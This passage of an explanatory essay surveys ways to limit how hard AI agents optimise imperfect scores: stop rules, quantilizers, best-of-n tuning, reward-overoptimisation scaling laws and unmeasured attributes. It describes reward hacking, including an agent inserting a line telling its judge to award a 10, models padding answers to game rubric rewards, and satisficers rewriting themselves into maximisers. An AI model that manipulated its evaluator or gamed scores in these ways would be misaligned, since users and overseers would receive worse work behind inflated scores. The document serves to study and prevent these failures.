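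Without such evidence, running more rounds is a gamble, though the cost is known. Three more rounds cost 12 cents. If the only possible reward is a late gain worth 20 cents, running all three is worthwhile on average only when the chance of that gain is above 60%. If the gain would be worth $2, a chance just over 6% is enough.

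## The case for limiting how strongly an agent optimises

A stop rule limits how long an agent works, but an agent may need only one round to find a serious flaw in the score. Suppose that in its first revision the agent adds a line telling the judge to award a 10, and the judge does. A quality threshold of 8 accepts this version, a keep-best rule saves it, and a marginal-gain rule ends the loop because the score can't rise. The fourth response is to limit how strongly the agent optimises. Its supporters argue that a score is usually most reliable for ordinary outputs, which resemble the ones people checked it on, and least reliable at its extremes. They conclude that the agent shouldn't search for extreme scores, however many rounds it has.

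### Why a modest goal is not enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his book *Superintelligence* that giving an agent a modest goal to avoid extremes doesn't limit its effort. *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion post about the book, summarises his example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it appears to have made them, the agent can still become more certain that there are ten, and given its goal, doing so is always worth more than stopping.

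Suppose the agent is 99% sure it has ten paperclips after its first count, and each time it recounts and replaces any missing paperclips, it removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. If having ten paperclips is worth $1, the first recount is worth 0.9 cents, the second 0.09 cents and the third 0.009 cents. The gains shrink but never reach zero. If counting is free and the agent values nothing else, it has no reason to stop, and a very capable agent might keep acquiring equipment to count with.

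The marginal-gain rule would stop the recounting, because at 1 cent per recount, even the first costs more than it is worth. But the price has to cover everything the agent uses up. Otherwise, an agent that can use other people's computers for free would keep recounting on those machines.

*A Little Puzzle about Termination* considers lowering the required probability of having the paperclips to, say, 95%. The post suggests that the agent would then check whether the probability was really 95%, and so on without end. The goal could avoid this by referring to the agent's own estimate, which a program can read directly. However, once that estimate reached 95%, the agent would still have no reason to prefer stopping to checking again.

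Language-model agents usually run inside a program that can stop them, so they are unlikely to recount forever. But Yang and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in coding agents, which may keep working after their own tests have passed.

### A satisficer may create a maximiser

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) makes a related objection to satisficing. His satisficer aims only for its expected number of paperclips to reach a target. If the target is nine, a 90% chance of having made ten is enough. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected number. If the task is complicated and the satisficer can rewrite its own program, the easiest way to reach nine may be to turn itself into a maximiser. The maximiser won't stop at nine, but the satisficer's goal doesn't penalise going past nine.

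This shows that a satisficer may have no reason to avoid creating a maximiser, which is less than the title claims. A satisficer that can easily make nine paperclips by ordinary means does not need a maximiser. A reader's comment under the post describes a case in which a satisficer does need to become one. Sally, a satisficer whose target is an expected nine paperclips, enters a game that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she will take the 9, so her expected number before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would refuse the 9, bringing the expected number up to 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

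Sally could also avoid the rewrite by deciding before the toss to refuse the 9. But a satisficer that plans this way already behaves like a maximiser in this game. Another commenter proposes a goal in which paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing, so the agent gains nothing by becoming an ordinary maximiser. Armstrong replies that this agent is itself a maximiser, with a limit on the value it can obtain. Bostrom's argument then applies, and the agent may go on counting its nine paperclips.

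A version of this problem can arise even when an agent doesn't rewrite itself. Many coding agents can start a second agent, and an agent that needs a score of 8 could tell the second one to get the highest score it can. The threshold constrains the score but not the method, so an honest report and a report containing an instruction to the judge both satisfy it.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that also considers how ordinary an action is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design, which Taylor named a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by score, keeps those that make up the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks one of them at random.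 Actions that were more likely in the base distribution are still more likely to be picked.

In the report example, the base distribution could be the drafts that the generator writes without access to the score. To approximate a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, the program could collect 100 such drafts and return one of the ten highest-scoring at random. With *q* = 1, it would choose at random from all the drafts. As *q* approaches 0, the program behaves more like a maximiser limited to drafts the generator might ordinarily write.

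The design comes with a guarantee. If *D*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* in the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*,

as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out. Discarding the lower-scoring actions leaves a fraction *q* of the original probability, so the program has to multiply what remains by 1/*q* to make it add up to 1. No action becomes more likely than that. If every action has some expected harm, which may be zero, adding up the harm over all actions gives the same limit for the total: the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution.

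Suppose that one ordinary draft in 10,000 contains a line telling the judge to award a 10. With *q* = 0.01, the chance of returning such a draft is at most

0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01,

or one in 100. It reaches this limit only if all such drafts are in the top 1%. If the line had no effect on the score, the chance would stay at one in 10,000. A maximiser that searched every possible draft would be certain to choose one with the line if the judge preferred it to everything else.

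The user therefore only needs to know how much harm the base distribution causes on average, not which high-scoring drafts are harmful. According to *When to use quantilization*, a quantilizer also gets the highest possible expected score under the same limit. If no action may become more than 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, the best policy makes the top-scoring actions 100 times as likely until it has no probability left to assign, which happens after exactly the top 1%.

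A commenter on *Explained simply* suggests that taking the best of *n* drafts is simpler and almost as good. The harm guarantee carries over, because choosing among *n* independent drafts makes no draft more than *n* times as likely. The best of 100 drafts contains the instruction to the judge at most about one time in 100, as with *q* = 0.01. On average it scores at the 99.0th percentile of ordinary drafts, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer. A program that selects from a fixed number of drafts therefore already limits its optimisation, though the limit weakens as the number grows.

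MIRI argues that quantilizers can also avoid Armstrong's objection. If people would almost never respond to a request for a report by building a maximiser, the base distribution gives that action a very low probability, and the quantilizer can raise it by a factor of at most 1/*q*. If the base probability is one in a million and *q* = 0.01, the chance that the quantilizer builds a maximiser is at most one in 10,000.

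### Choosing the base distribution and q

The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. If a developer has trained the generator on the judge's scores, its ordinary drafts may already contain the padding that the judge scores highly, and staying close to those drafts does little to remove it. A cautious base distribution can also be useless, because a quantilizer can't solve a problem that none of the ordinary drafts solves.

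The base rate of harm is also hard to estimate. Nobody can confirm a rate of one in 10,000 from a few hundred drafts. If none of 300 drafts contains an instruction to the judge, the true rate could still plausibly be 1%, and with *q* = 0.01 the guarantee would then allow such a draft every time.

Choosing *q* means trading off a higher score against a stronger guarantee. Suppose a draft at the bottom of the ranking is worth nothing, one at the top is worth $1, and the value rises evenly between them. Suppose also that one draft in 10,000 does $10 of harm that the score does not measure. The table shows what the user is guaranteed.

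| *q* | Average value before harm | Largest possible expected harm | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50¢ | 0.1¢ | 49.9¢ |
| 0.1 | 95¢ | 1¢ | 94¢ |
| 0.05 | 97.5¢ | 2¢ | 95.5¢ |
| 0.01 | 99.5¢ | 10¢ | 89.5¢ |
| 0.001 | 99.95¢ | 100¢ | about 0¢ |

Choosing from the top 10% brings most of the benefit. Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% adds less than half a cent of value but also adds 90 cents of possible harm. If the harm were $1,000 instead of $10, the best choice in the table would be *q* = 1, and even that would guarantee only 40 cents.

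### Repeated use

MIRI's summary mentions repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. One reason is that small risks accumulate. If an agent writes 100 reports, each with an independent 1 in 100 chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful report is about 63%, compared with about 1% under the base distribution.

A revision loop has a further problem because its rounds build on each other. Suppose that five small edits are harmless individually but together manipulate the judge, and that the generator would normally make all five in one run out of a million. If the program applies *q* = 0.1 separately in each round, each edit can become ten times as likely, so the sequence can become 10⁵ times as likely, rising from one in a million to one in ten.

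The program can avoid this by applying the rule to complete runs. It would let the agent finish many five-round loops without selecting anything along the way, then choose one at random from the top tenth. The manipulative sequence would then have a probability of at most one in 100,000. The drawback is that the program uses computation on many runs that it then discards.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to problems where each action affects later choices. Its algorithm finds the best policy in a reasonable time when the number of possible situations is limited. A document has too many possible versions for a program to list, so the algorithm doesn't apply directly to a loop that rewrites text.

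### Quantilizers in three games

Carey compared quantilizers with maximisers in three computer games, each with a proxy designed to differ from the true goal. In one, the agent had to drive a car out of a valley to a finishing line, but the proxy measured how far to the right the car was. In another, the agent controlled a hopping robot, and the proxy measured how far the robot leaned forward. The third was pinball, where the proxy was the game's score and the true goal penalised trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

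The maximisers learned by trial and error and exploited all three proxies. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers learned from people's recorded games, copying only the top fraction *q* by proxy score, while a plain imitator copied all the games.

The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on the true goal in every game. But they clearly beat the plain imitator only with the hopping robot, and only at *q* = 0.01. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than the imitator. Much of their advantage over the maximisers therefore came simply from copying people. Having less data to learn from may also have hurt the quantilizers, since *q* = 0.01 leaves about four of the 380 pinball recordings.

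Carey also worked out when the guarantee fails. It assumes that the score leaves out harms but not benefits. If the people in the recordings lose at most *k* points on average through things the score leaves out, then

expected true performance ≥ expected score − *k*/*q*.

This no longer holds if the score can also miss large benefits. Suppose careful reports tend to get low scores because they contain more qualifications. A quantilizer that discards the bottom 99% of reports may discard nearly all the careful ones, while an agent that imitates ordinary reports would still produce some. When the score may be wrong by any amount in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee. Of the three games, only pinball met the quantilizer's assumption, yet quantilizers did best with the hopping robot, so the theory was a poor guide to where the method helped.

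### Aiming for an average instead of a maximum

A satisficer's target is a minimum, so a maximiser also meets it. An aspiration-based policy aims for a particular expected score, and exceeding that score counts as a miss. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests a similar goal, which is met only if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. Creating a maximiser would overshoot this range, so the agent has a reason not to create one.

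To reach the target exactly, the agent can choose at random between a lower and a higher option. If one approach to the report has an expected score of 6 and another of 10, an agent with an aspiration of 9 takes the second with probability

(9 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 3/4.

In a task with several steps, the agent works out what it needs at later steps to reach its overall target. If Sally's aspiration were 8.75 paperclips, she would need an average of 9.5 after winning the toss, because losing gives her 8. She would therefore refuse the offer of 9 half the time. She can work this out before the game, so she doesn't have to rewrite herself.

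However, results can meet the aspiration on average and still include the outputs the user wants to avoid. In the report example, three quarters of the results come from the approach that scores 10, which may be the one that manipulates the judge. The agent would do better to pick drafts whose individual scores are close to the aspiration. The user then has to know the range in which the score is reliable. If invented citations raise a weak report from 6 to 8, an aspiration of 8 won't prevent them. The policy also passes over a sound report that deserves a 10, because its score is too far from the aspiration.

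### Stopping before the proxy can mislead

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, limit optimisation by stopping it early. They studied training in small artificial environments, such as grids in which an agent learns to reach a corner. In each experiment, they optimised a proxy more and more strongly and measured the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. That share depends on the environments and proxies they chose, so it is not an estimate for language-model agents.

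The explanation is geometric. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, can be represented by how often it takes each action in each situation. Every policy is a point in a space with flat boundaries, and a reward is a direction in that space. The angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they differ. The two rewards rank all policies identically at 0 degrees and in opposite order at 180 degrees.

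A room with straight walls is a two-dimensional example. Suppose that the true reward increases towards the north, while the proxy increases fastest in a direction 30 degrees north of east, so the two directions are 60 degrees apart. An agent that follows the proxy from the middle of the room moves partly north and gains 0.5 units of true reward per metre. Then it reaches a wall that runs south-east. Following the wall still raises the proxy by 0.26 units per metre, but the agent loses 0.71 units of true reward per metre.

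The user doesn't know the direction of the true reward, but may know that it is within some angle θ of the proxy. The rule is to stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the steepest possible gain.

The agent stops when moving further could reduce some possible true reward within angle θ of the proxy. Suppose the agent is moving at an angle φ to the proxy. The furthest possible true reward on the other side of the proxy is at an angle of φ + θ to the agent's path. Moving along the path reduces that reward if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which is equivalent to the inequality. For θ = 60 degrees, the agent must stop when its rate of gain drops below 87% of the steepest possible rate. It gains at the full rate while crossing the room but at only 26% of that rate along the wall, so it stops when it reaches the wall. For θ = 10 degrees, the limit is 17%, so it would continue along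 the wall.

The rule can also make the agent miss out on true reward. Suppose instead that the true reward increases in a direction 30 degrees south of east, still 60 degrees from the proxy but on its other side. The agent would now gain 0.97 units of true reward per metre by following the wall. The rule still stops the agent, because nobody can tell from the proxy alone which of the two directions is the true one.

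When Karwowski and colleagues used the rule, the true reward didn't fall in any experiment. But stopping early lost a large share of the reward, between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The losses tended to be smaller when the angle was small. The researchers recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a decline is essential.

The method requires an upper limit on the angle, which the user might estimate by having experts judge the true reward of some policies. A limit that is too high only makes the agent stop earlier than necessary, but with one that is too low, the true reward may fall as far as it would have without the rule. A program also has to measure how far each step changes the policy. This is possible on a small grid, but nobody has an equally clear measure for an agent rewriting a report.

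Karwowski and colleagues' rule can still give a reason to stop when another round would use no resources. If the round would change a lot for a small gain in the score, errors in the proxy could outweigh that gain. Under the marginal-gain rule, the same round would be worth running as long as the score was likely to rise at all.

### How many drafts to choose from

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-*n* selection. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, so *u* = 0.9 means a draft scores higher than 90% of the generator's ordinary drafts. The percentile of the highest-scoring of *n* drafts has the probability density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, which shifts towards 1 as *n* increases. Whether extra drafts help depends on how true quality changes as the percentile rises.

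| True quality near the bottom of the ranking | True quality near the top | Effect of choosing from more drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Quality keeps improving |
| Rises with the score | Falls as the score rises | Quality improves up to a best *n*, then declines |
| Falls as the score rises | Rises with the score | Quality declines at first, then improves |
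| Falls as the score rises | Falls as the score rises | Quality declines from the start |

An intermediate *n* can therefore be best only if the score is accurate for the worst drafts but misleading for the highest-scoring ones. Random error alone doesn't make an intermediate *n* best in the simple model described earlier, where a higher score always means higher expected quality.

Khalaf and colleagues overgeneralise when they state that, for any bounded measure of true quality, quality has at most one peak or trough as *n* grows. Suppose the bottom half of drafts are bad, those between the 50th and 99th percentiles are good, the next 0.99% are padded and bad, and the top 0.01% are good. The chance that the top-ranked draft is good is then 49% with one draft, 92% with five, about 6% with 500 and over 99% with 50,000, so quality has a peak and then a trough. The table is reliable if quality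 changes direction no more than once along the ranking.

Even then, the best number of drafts may be one. If a draft's true quality is proportional to √*u* (1 − *u*), where *u* is its position in the ranking from 0 (bottom) to 1 (top), quality peaks a third of the way up. The higher-ranked of two drafts is then worse on average than a single draft.

The paper's own simple example has its peak much higher. True quality is proportional to *u*¹²(1 − *u*), so it rises until about the 92nd percentile and then drops to zero. The average quality of the best of *n* drafts is proportional to

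*n* / [(*n* + 12)(*n* + 13)].

The next table gives results from this formula, scaled so that the best possible draft has a quality of 1.

| Drafts | Average score percentile | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 12 or 13 | 92–93 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 98 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.27 |

The score keeps rising as the number of drafts grows, so the program can't find the best number of drafts from the score alone. Going from 12 drafts to 100 would cost the user about eight times as much and produce a result less than half as good.

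### How HedgeTune finds the best number

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a sample of drafts that have both a proxy score and a true score. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, then looks for the *n* at which a small increase would no longer change average true quality. For best-of-*n*, this means solving

∫ *r*(*u*)(1 + *n* ln *u*)*u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u* = 0,

where *r*(*u*) is the true quality at percentile *u* and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The factor 1 + *n* ln *u* shows which drafts become more likely as *n* increases. With 12 drafts, it is positive above the 92nd percentile and negative below. HedgeTune has found a balance when the quality gained from the drafts that become more likely equals the quality lost from the others. It then rounds *n* to a whole number. The equation also holds at a trough, so a user should check that quality is lower on both sides.

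HedgeTune can also set the strength of two alternatives to best-of-*n*. One, soft best-of-*n*, usually picks a high-scoring draft but sometimes a lower one, with probability proportional to e^(λ*u*), where *u* is the draft's percentile as a fraction. If three drafts are at the 50th, 80th and 95th percentiles and λ = 5, it picks them about 7%, 30% and 63% of the time. With λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the method gets closer to always picking the best draft.

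Khalaf and colleagues introduce Best-of-Poisson, which generates a random number of drafts for each task and returns the best one. The number is 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with average μ. Best-of-Poisson's average score comes very close to the highest that any method can achieve for a given departure from the generator's ordinary output. Since μ doesn't have to be a whole number, the user can also adjust the strength of selection more finely than with a fixed *n*.

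### Results with deliberate and natural errors

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and treated a model's scores as the true quality. They made a proxy by reversing its relationship to true quality for the highest-scoring summaries. As *n* increased, true quality rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found the peak. Even when only the top 5% of scores were wrong, soft best-of-*n* with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n* with about 50 or more drafts. Because the researchers built the flaw into the proxy, the experiment shows that the method can handle such a flaw but doesn't measure how common such flaws are.

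A second experiment used errors that arose in training. The researchers trained small scoring models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons of two answers. A larger scoring model, trained on human preferences, supplied the comparisons and served as the true standard. In some cases the researchers reversed a random quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. They then applied the small models to 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts.

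As the number of drafts grew, true quality often rose and then fell, especially when the scoring model had been trained on fewer or noisier comparisons. With some scoring models it fell from the first extra draft, so the best choice was to pick a draft at random. With others it fell or stayed level at first and rose only with many drafts. Where there was a peak, soft best-of-*n* with the right λ could reach it and then stay almost level as more drafts were added. A user can't tell in advance which pattern a new judge will produce, and a rule of always using few drafts would sometimes be wrong. The answers came from a model with 1.4 billion parameters, much smaller than current commercial ones, so the best numbers from this experiment are unlikely to carry over.

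HedgeTune needs more information about the proxy's errors than the other methods, because it requires true scores for a sample of drafts. Khalaf and colleagues point out that the calibration is needed only once and suggest using a more expensive judge to supply the scores. The algorithm would then find the best number of drafts according to that judge, so it would not correct for any mistakes the judge shares with the cheaper one. People could grade the sample instead, but they would need to grade enough high-scoring drafts to show whether quality falls among those with the highest proxy scores. A random sample of 100 drafts contains only about five from the top 5%.

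The mathematics also assumes that the generator writes each draft independently of the score, so it doesn't apply to a revision loop, where the generator reads the judge's comments. A user could still choose an iteration cap by doing test runs and having people grade every version. The cap would have been about one revision for most qualities of Pan and colleagues' GPT-3.5 essays. The user would have to repeat the test runs after changing the generator, because a more capable one might exploit the judge's errors in fewer rounds.

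## Does quality fall or only level off as the score rises?

An iteration cap is easy to set too high, and the harm depends on how true quality changes in the extra rounds. If quality levels off, the user still gets a good report but pays for rounds that achieve nothing, at 4 cents each in the earlier example. If quality falls, each extra round makes the report worse, and a keep-best rule that relies on the score gives no protection.

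### Random errors

In the earlier example of random error, half of a draft's lead over the average score was luck, because quality and the judge's independent error followed bell curves with the same spread. If both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a draft that scores 4 therefore has an expected quality of 2. With means of 0, the general formula is

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

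If the error had a variance of 3, the same draft would have an expected quality of 1.

A larger search still improves quality. The best of 10 drafts has an average score of 2.2 and a quality of 1.1, while the best of 10,000 has a score of 5.4 and a quality of 2.7. Both quality and the gap between score and quality more than double. But further gains take many more drafts. Going from 10 drafts to 100 adds 0.7 to quality, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.4. A user would stop at some point because of the cost, but going on too long would waste money without lowering quality.

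### Rare but enormous errors

This result depends on large errors being very rare. With the bell curve above, an error of 4 or more occurs about once in 30,000 drafts, so a very high score usually requires a good draft as well as a lucky error. Measuring a program's speed can produce heavy-tailed errors, which are usually modest but occasionally enormous. If an agent reports that its new program is 10,000 times faster, a timing fault is a more likely explanation than a real speedup.

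In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider an agent that accepts any output whose score exceeds a threshold. They prove that raising the threshold without limit brings the expected quality of accepted outputs back to the average for all outputs if the error in the score is heavy-tailed, independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. If the error is independent of quality and its tails are light enough, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead rises without limit.

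The table gives the expected quality of a draft with a given score under three kinds of error. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom. The last column adapts an example from Kwa and colleagues, in which the judge is exactly right about unusually good or bad drafts (quality above 1 or below −1) but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on ordinary ones.

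| Score | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error | Error on ordinary drafts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With the heavy-tailed error, expected quality is lower at a score of 20 than at a score of 4. About one draft in 7,000 would score above 20, so a large search would find some. The heavy-tailed error also has a larger variance, 3 instead of 1, but that does not explain the fall, because a normal error with a variance of 3 would still imply an expected quality of 5 at a score of 20. Someone who searched for the highest score would end up with a draft of roughly ordinary quality. They would lose the gain from a smaller search, but would do about as well as if they had not searched at all.

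The last column shows that quality can also fall without heavy tails. The judge's errors average zero at every level of quality, but a draft of quality 4 is so rare that a score of 4 almost always belongs to an overrated ordinary draft. As the score rises, expected quality in this example approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best ordinary drafts need the smallest error in their favour to get an extreme score. Their point still holds, since expected quality stays below 1 however high the score.

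They also tested two open scoring models for heavy tails. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts by a chat model appeared approximately normal, and a search for unusually high-scoring texts found only small gains. This is some evidence against rare, enormous errors in these models, though the researchers could search only a tiny part of the possible texts. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 cannot give an extreme score. Profit and running speed have no such ceiling, and imposing one can create a different problem. For example, a trading agent whose reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss has no reason to avoid a much larger loss.

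### The best-of-*n* curve

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the classic measurements of falling quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to grade enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a scoring model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold-standard evaluator, and treated its scores as true quality. They used 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They then used a proxy to pick the answer it scored highest out of *n* answers to a prompt, and scored that answer with the gold-standard evaluator. Any disagreement between the two was by definition an error in the proxy.

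The gold score followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *R* is the gain over a single answer, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. The distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the selection changes the probabilities of the model's original answers. For best-of-*n*, the divergence depends only on *n*:

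*d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, for example, the curve peaks at *d* = 2.5, where its slope, *a* − 2*bd*, is zero. Then *d*² = 6.25, and since (*n* − 1)/*n* is nearly 1, ln *n* is about 7.25 and *n* is about 1,400. The next table compares this curve with the curve for a proxy whose *b* is twice as large, and with the random errors described earlier.

| Drafts | *d* | Quality with normal errors only | Quality with *b* = 0.2 | Quality with *b* = 0.4 |
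|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 2.36 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 1.22 | −0.42 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

With normally distributed errors, quality is close to *d*, so it nearly follows the same curve with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The constant *b* therefore determines whether quality falls. With *b* = 0.2, quality falls, but so slowly that the best of 60,000 drafts is about as good as the best of 80. A user who tested a few values of *n* would probably conclude that quality had levelled off. With *b* = 0.4, quality peaks at about 12 drafts, and by 1,400 the whole gain is lost.

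Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and tested it on new data up to *n* = 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data. In their experiments, *b* fell steadily as the proxy got larger, and more training comparisons also reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

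Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal failure, in which selection favours answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error depends on quality, so that features that inflate the score also make answers worse. These explanations are compatible, and neither group tested them directly. Kwa and colleagues also don't rule out heavy-tailed errors in the 2022 scoring models.

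The gold-standard evaluator was a model from the same family as the proxies, and its mistakes counted as true quality. The experiment therefore can't show how far the chosen answers fell by human standards. Like HedgeTune, the formula for *d* assumes independent drafts, so the curve does not give a number of rounds for a revision loop.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied training methods that use no separate scoring model, and used a GPT-4 judge to estimate true quality. The 2022 paper's formula for training, *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), also fitted these results, but a quadratic in *d*, the general form of the best-of-*n* curve, fitted them about equally well. The evidence that quality rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for either formula.

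*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) updated the best-of-*n* experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard evaluator, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 drafts per prompt. The researchers varied the number of training comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. This peak rose roughly in line with √(log *M*), so each tenfold increase in data raised it by less than the one before. For the smallest proxies, a formula with log *M* fitted about as well.

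Their theory gives a reason for this slow growth. If quality has a standard deviation of σ, then in their model no method of selection can gain more than

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the permitted divergence (the maximum *d*²) and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain only so much information about which answers are good, and once *K* exceeds the second term, a stronger search can't raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting *K* grow in line with log(*pM*). For best-of-*n*, this means that the number of drafts should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, so an evaluator trained on little data justifies only a small search.

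This limit caps quality, but reaching it doesn't by itself make quality fall. One step in the proof shows that if the score is the best possible estimate of quality from the comparisons, the average quality of whatever the agent selects equals its average score, so a higher average score means higher average quality. Quality can fall only when the evaluator's estimate is worse than this, for instance because it has learned a rule that fails on unusual answers.

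Quality fell in some recent training runs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a run in which a model was trained with rubric scores to answer medical questions. On a separate set of questions, its gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions dropped from 26.8% to 19.9% in a run whose reward had reached about 0.50. The reward gave separate points for searching often, citing sources and using the right format, so the model could earn these points without finding the answer.

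*Better Call Reward* (2026) found that accuracy declined early in training on legal questions. At steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, the model answered 42, 37 and then 28 of 84 held-out questions correctly, while its proxy reward rose. The drop from 42 to 37 could easily be chance, but the final model's loss was too large for that. On a set of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that the original model had got right, and only 4 right that the original had got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

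These results show that current models can still lose quality in this way, but not how often a running agent does, because training can change a model's behaviour much more than a few rounds of revision can, and researchers who study reward hacking have reason to report the runs in which it occurs. The theorem by Khalaf and colleagues allows steady improvement as well as a rise followed by a decline, so the survey by Wang and colleagues overstates it by calling the rise and decline inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. Quality can also stay level, as precision did in Wahi's production system.

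### When the score leaves something out

The models so far treat quality as a single number that the judge measures badly. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a user who values several attributes, only some of which the score measures. All the attributes compete for limited resources, so the agent can keep raising the score as long as it can move resources from an unmeasured attribute to a measured one. If the process ever settles, every unmeasured attribute will therefore be at its minimum.

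Suppose an agent is scored on test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, while the user cares equally about coverage and simplicity. Easy tests barely complicate the code, but reaching rarely used branches may require extra hooks and artificial test objects. Suppose also that each attribute has a value from 0 to 10 and that their squares can add up to at most 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same kind of limit in an example about recommending content.

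| Coverage (the score) | Simplicity | Total value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The total rises, stays almost level and then falls below where it started. Simplicity falls by 1.6 points during the first 3.2-point rise in coverage, and by 2.8 points during the last 0.4-point rise. The judge measures coverage perfectly throughout, so averaging several scores or using a more precise coverage tool wouldn't help.

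Here the loss is limited because simplicity can't fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two conditions under which the loss can grow without limit. First, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad for the user. Second, at least one unmeasured attribute must be able to fall far enough, as simplicity could if the agent could keep making the code more tangled forever. When both conditions hold, quality eventually falls whichever optimisation method the agent uses.

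The conclusion depends on the attributes competing. In a neglected codebase, deleting unused code that no test runs raises coverage and makes the program simpler, so both can improve until the obvious waste is gone. Gricha's codebase gained thousands of tests while roughly quadrupling in size. This resembles the later stage, when coverage and simplicity compete, though the agent working on it was not pursuing a coverage score.

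One remedy is to hold the unmeasured attributes fixed. If the agent may not make the code larger or more complicated, gains in coverage are real gains. This is easy to require for file size but hard for everything else a user might care about. Another remedy is to change the score along the way. In the example, a user could reward coverage until it reaches about 7 and then reward simplicity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a user who keeps updating the score to reward the attributes that currently matter most can guarantee improvement for a while, provided that the user steps in often enough and the agent doesn't waste resources, meaning that it gives up simplicity only when this raises coverage. An agent that could wreck the code for a tiny gain in coverage might do so before the user's next check, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

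### Finding out which pattern a loop follows

The consequences of a generous cap depend on the kind of error in the score.

| Error in the score | What happens to quality as the score rises | Cost of going on too long |
|---|---|---|
| Random, normal and independent of quality | It rises more and more slowly | The price of the extra rounds |
| Rare but enormous | It rises, then returns to that of an ordinary draft | The earlier gain as well |
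| Undeserved points for features that make the work worse | It may peak early or fall from the start | Possibly a result worse than the first draft |
| A valued attribute is missing and competes with measured ones | It rises, then falls | Possibly a very large loss |

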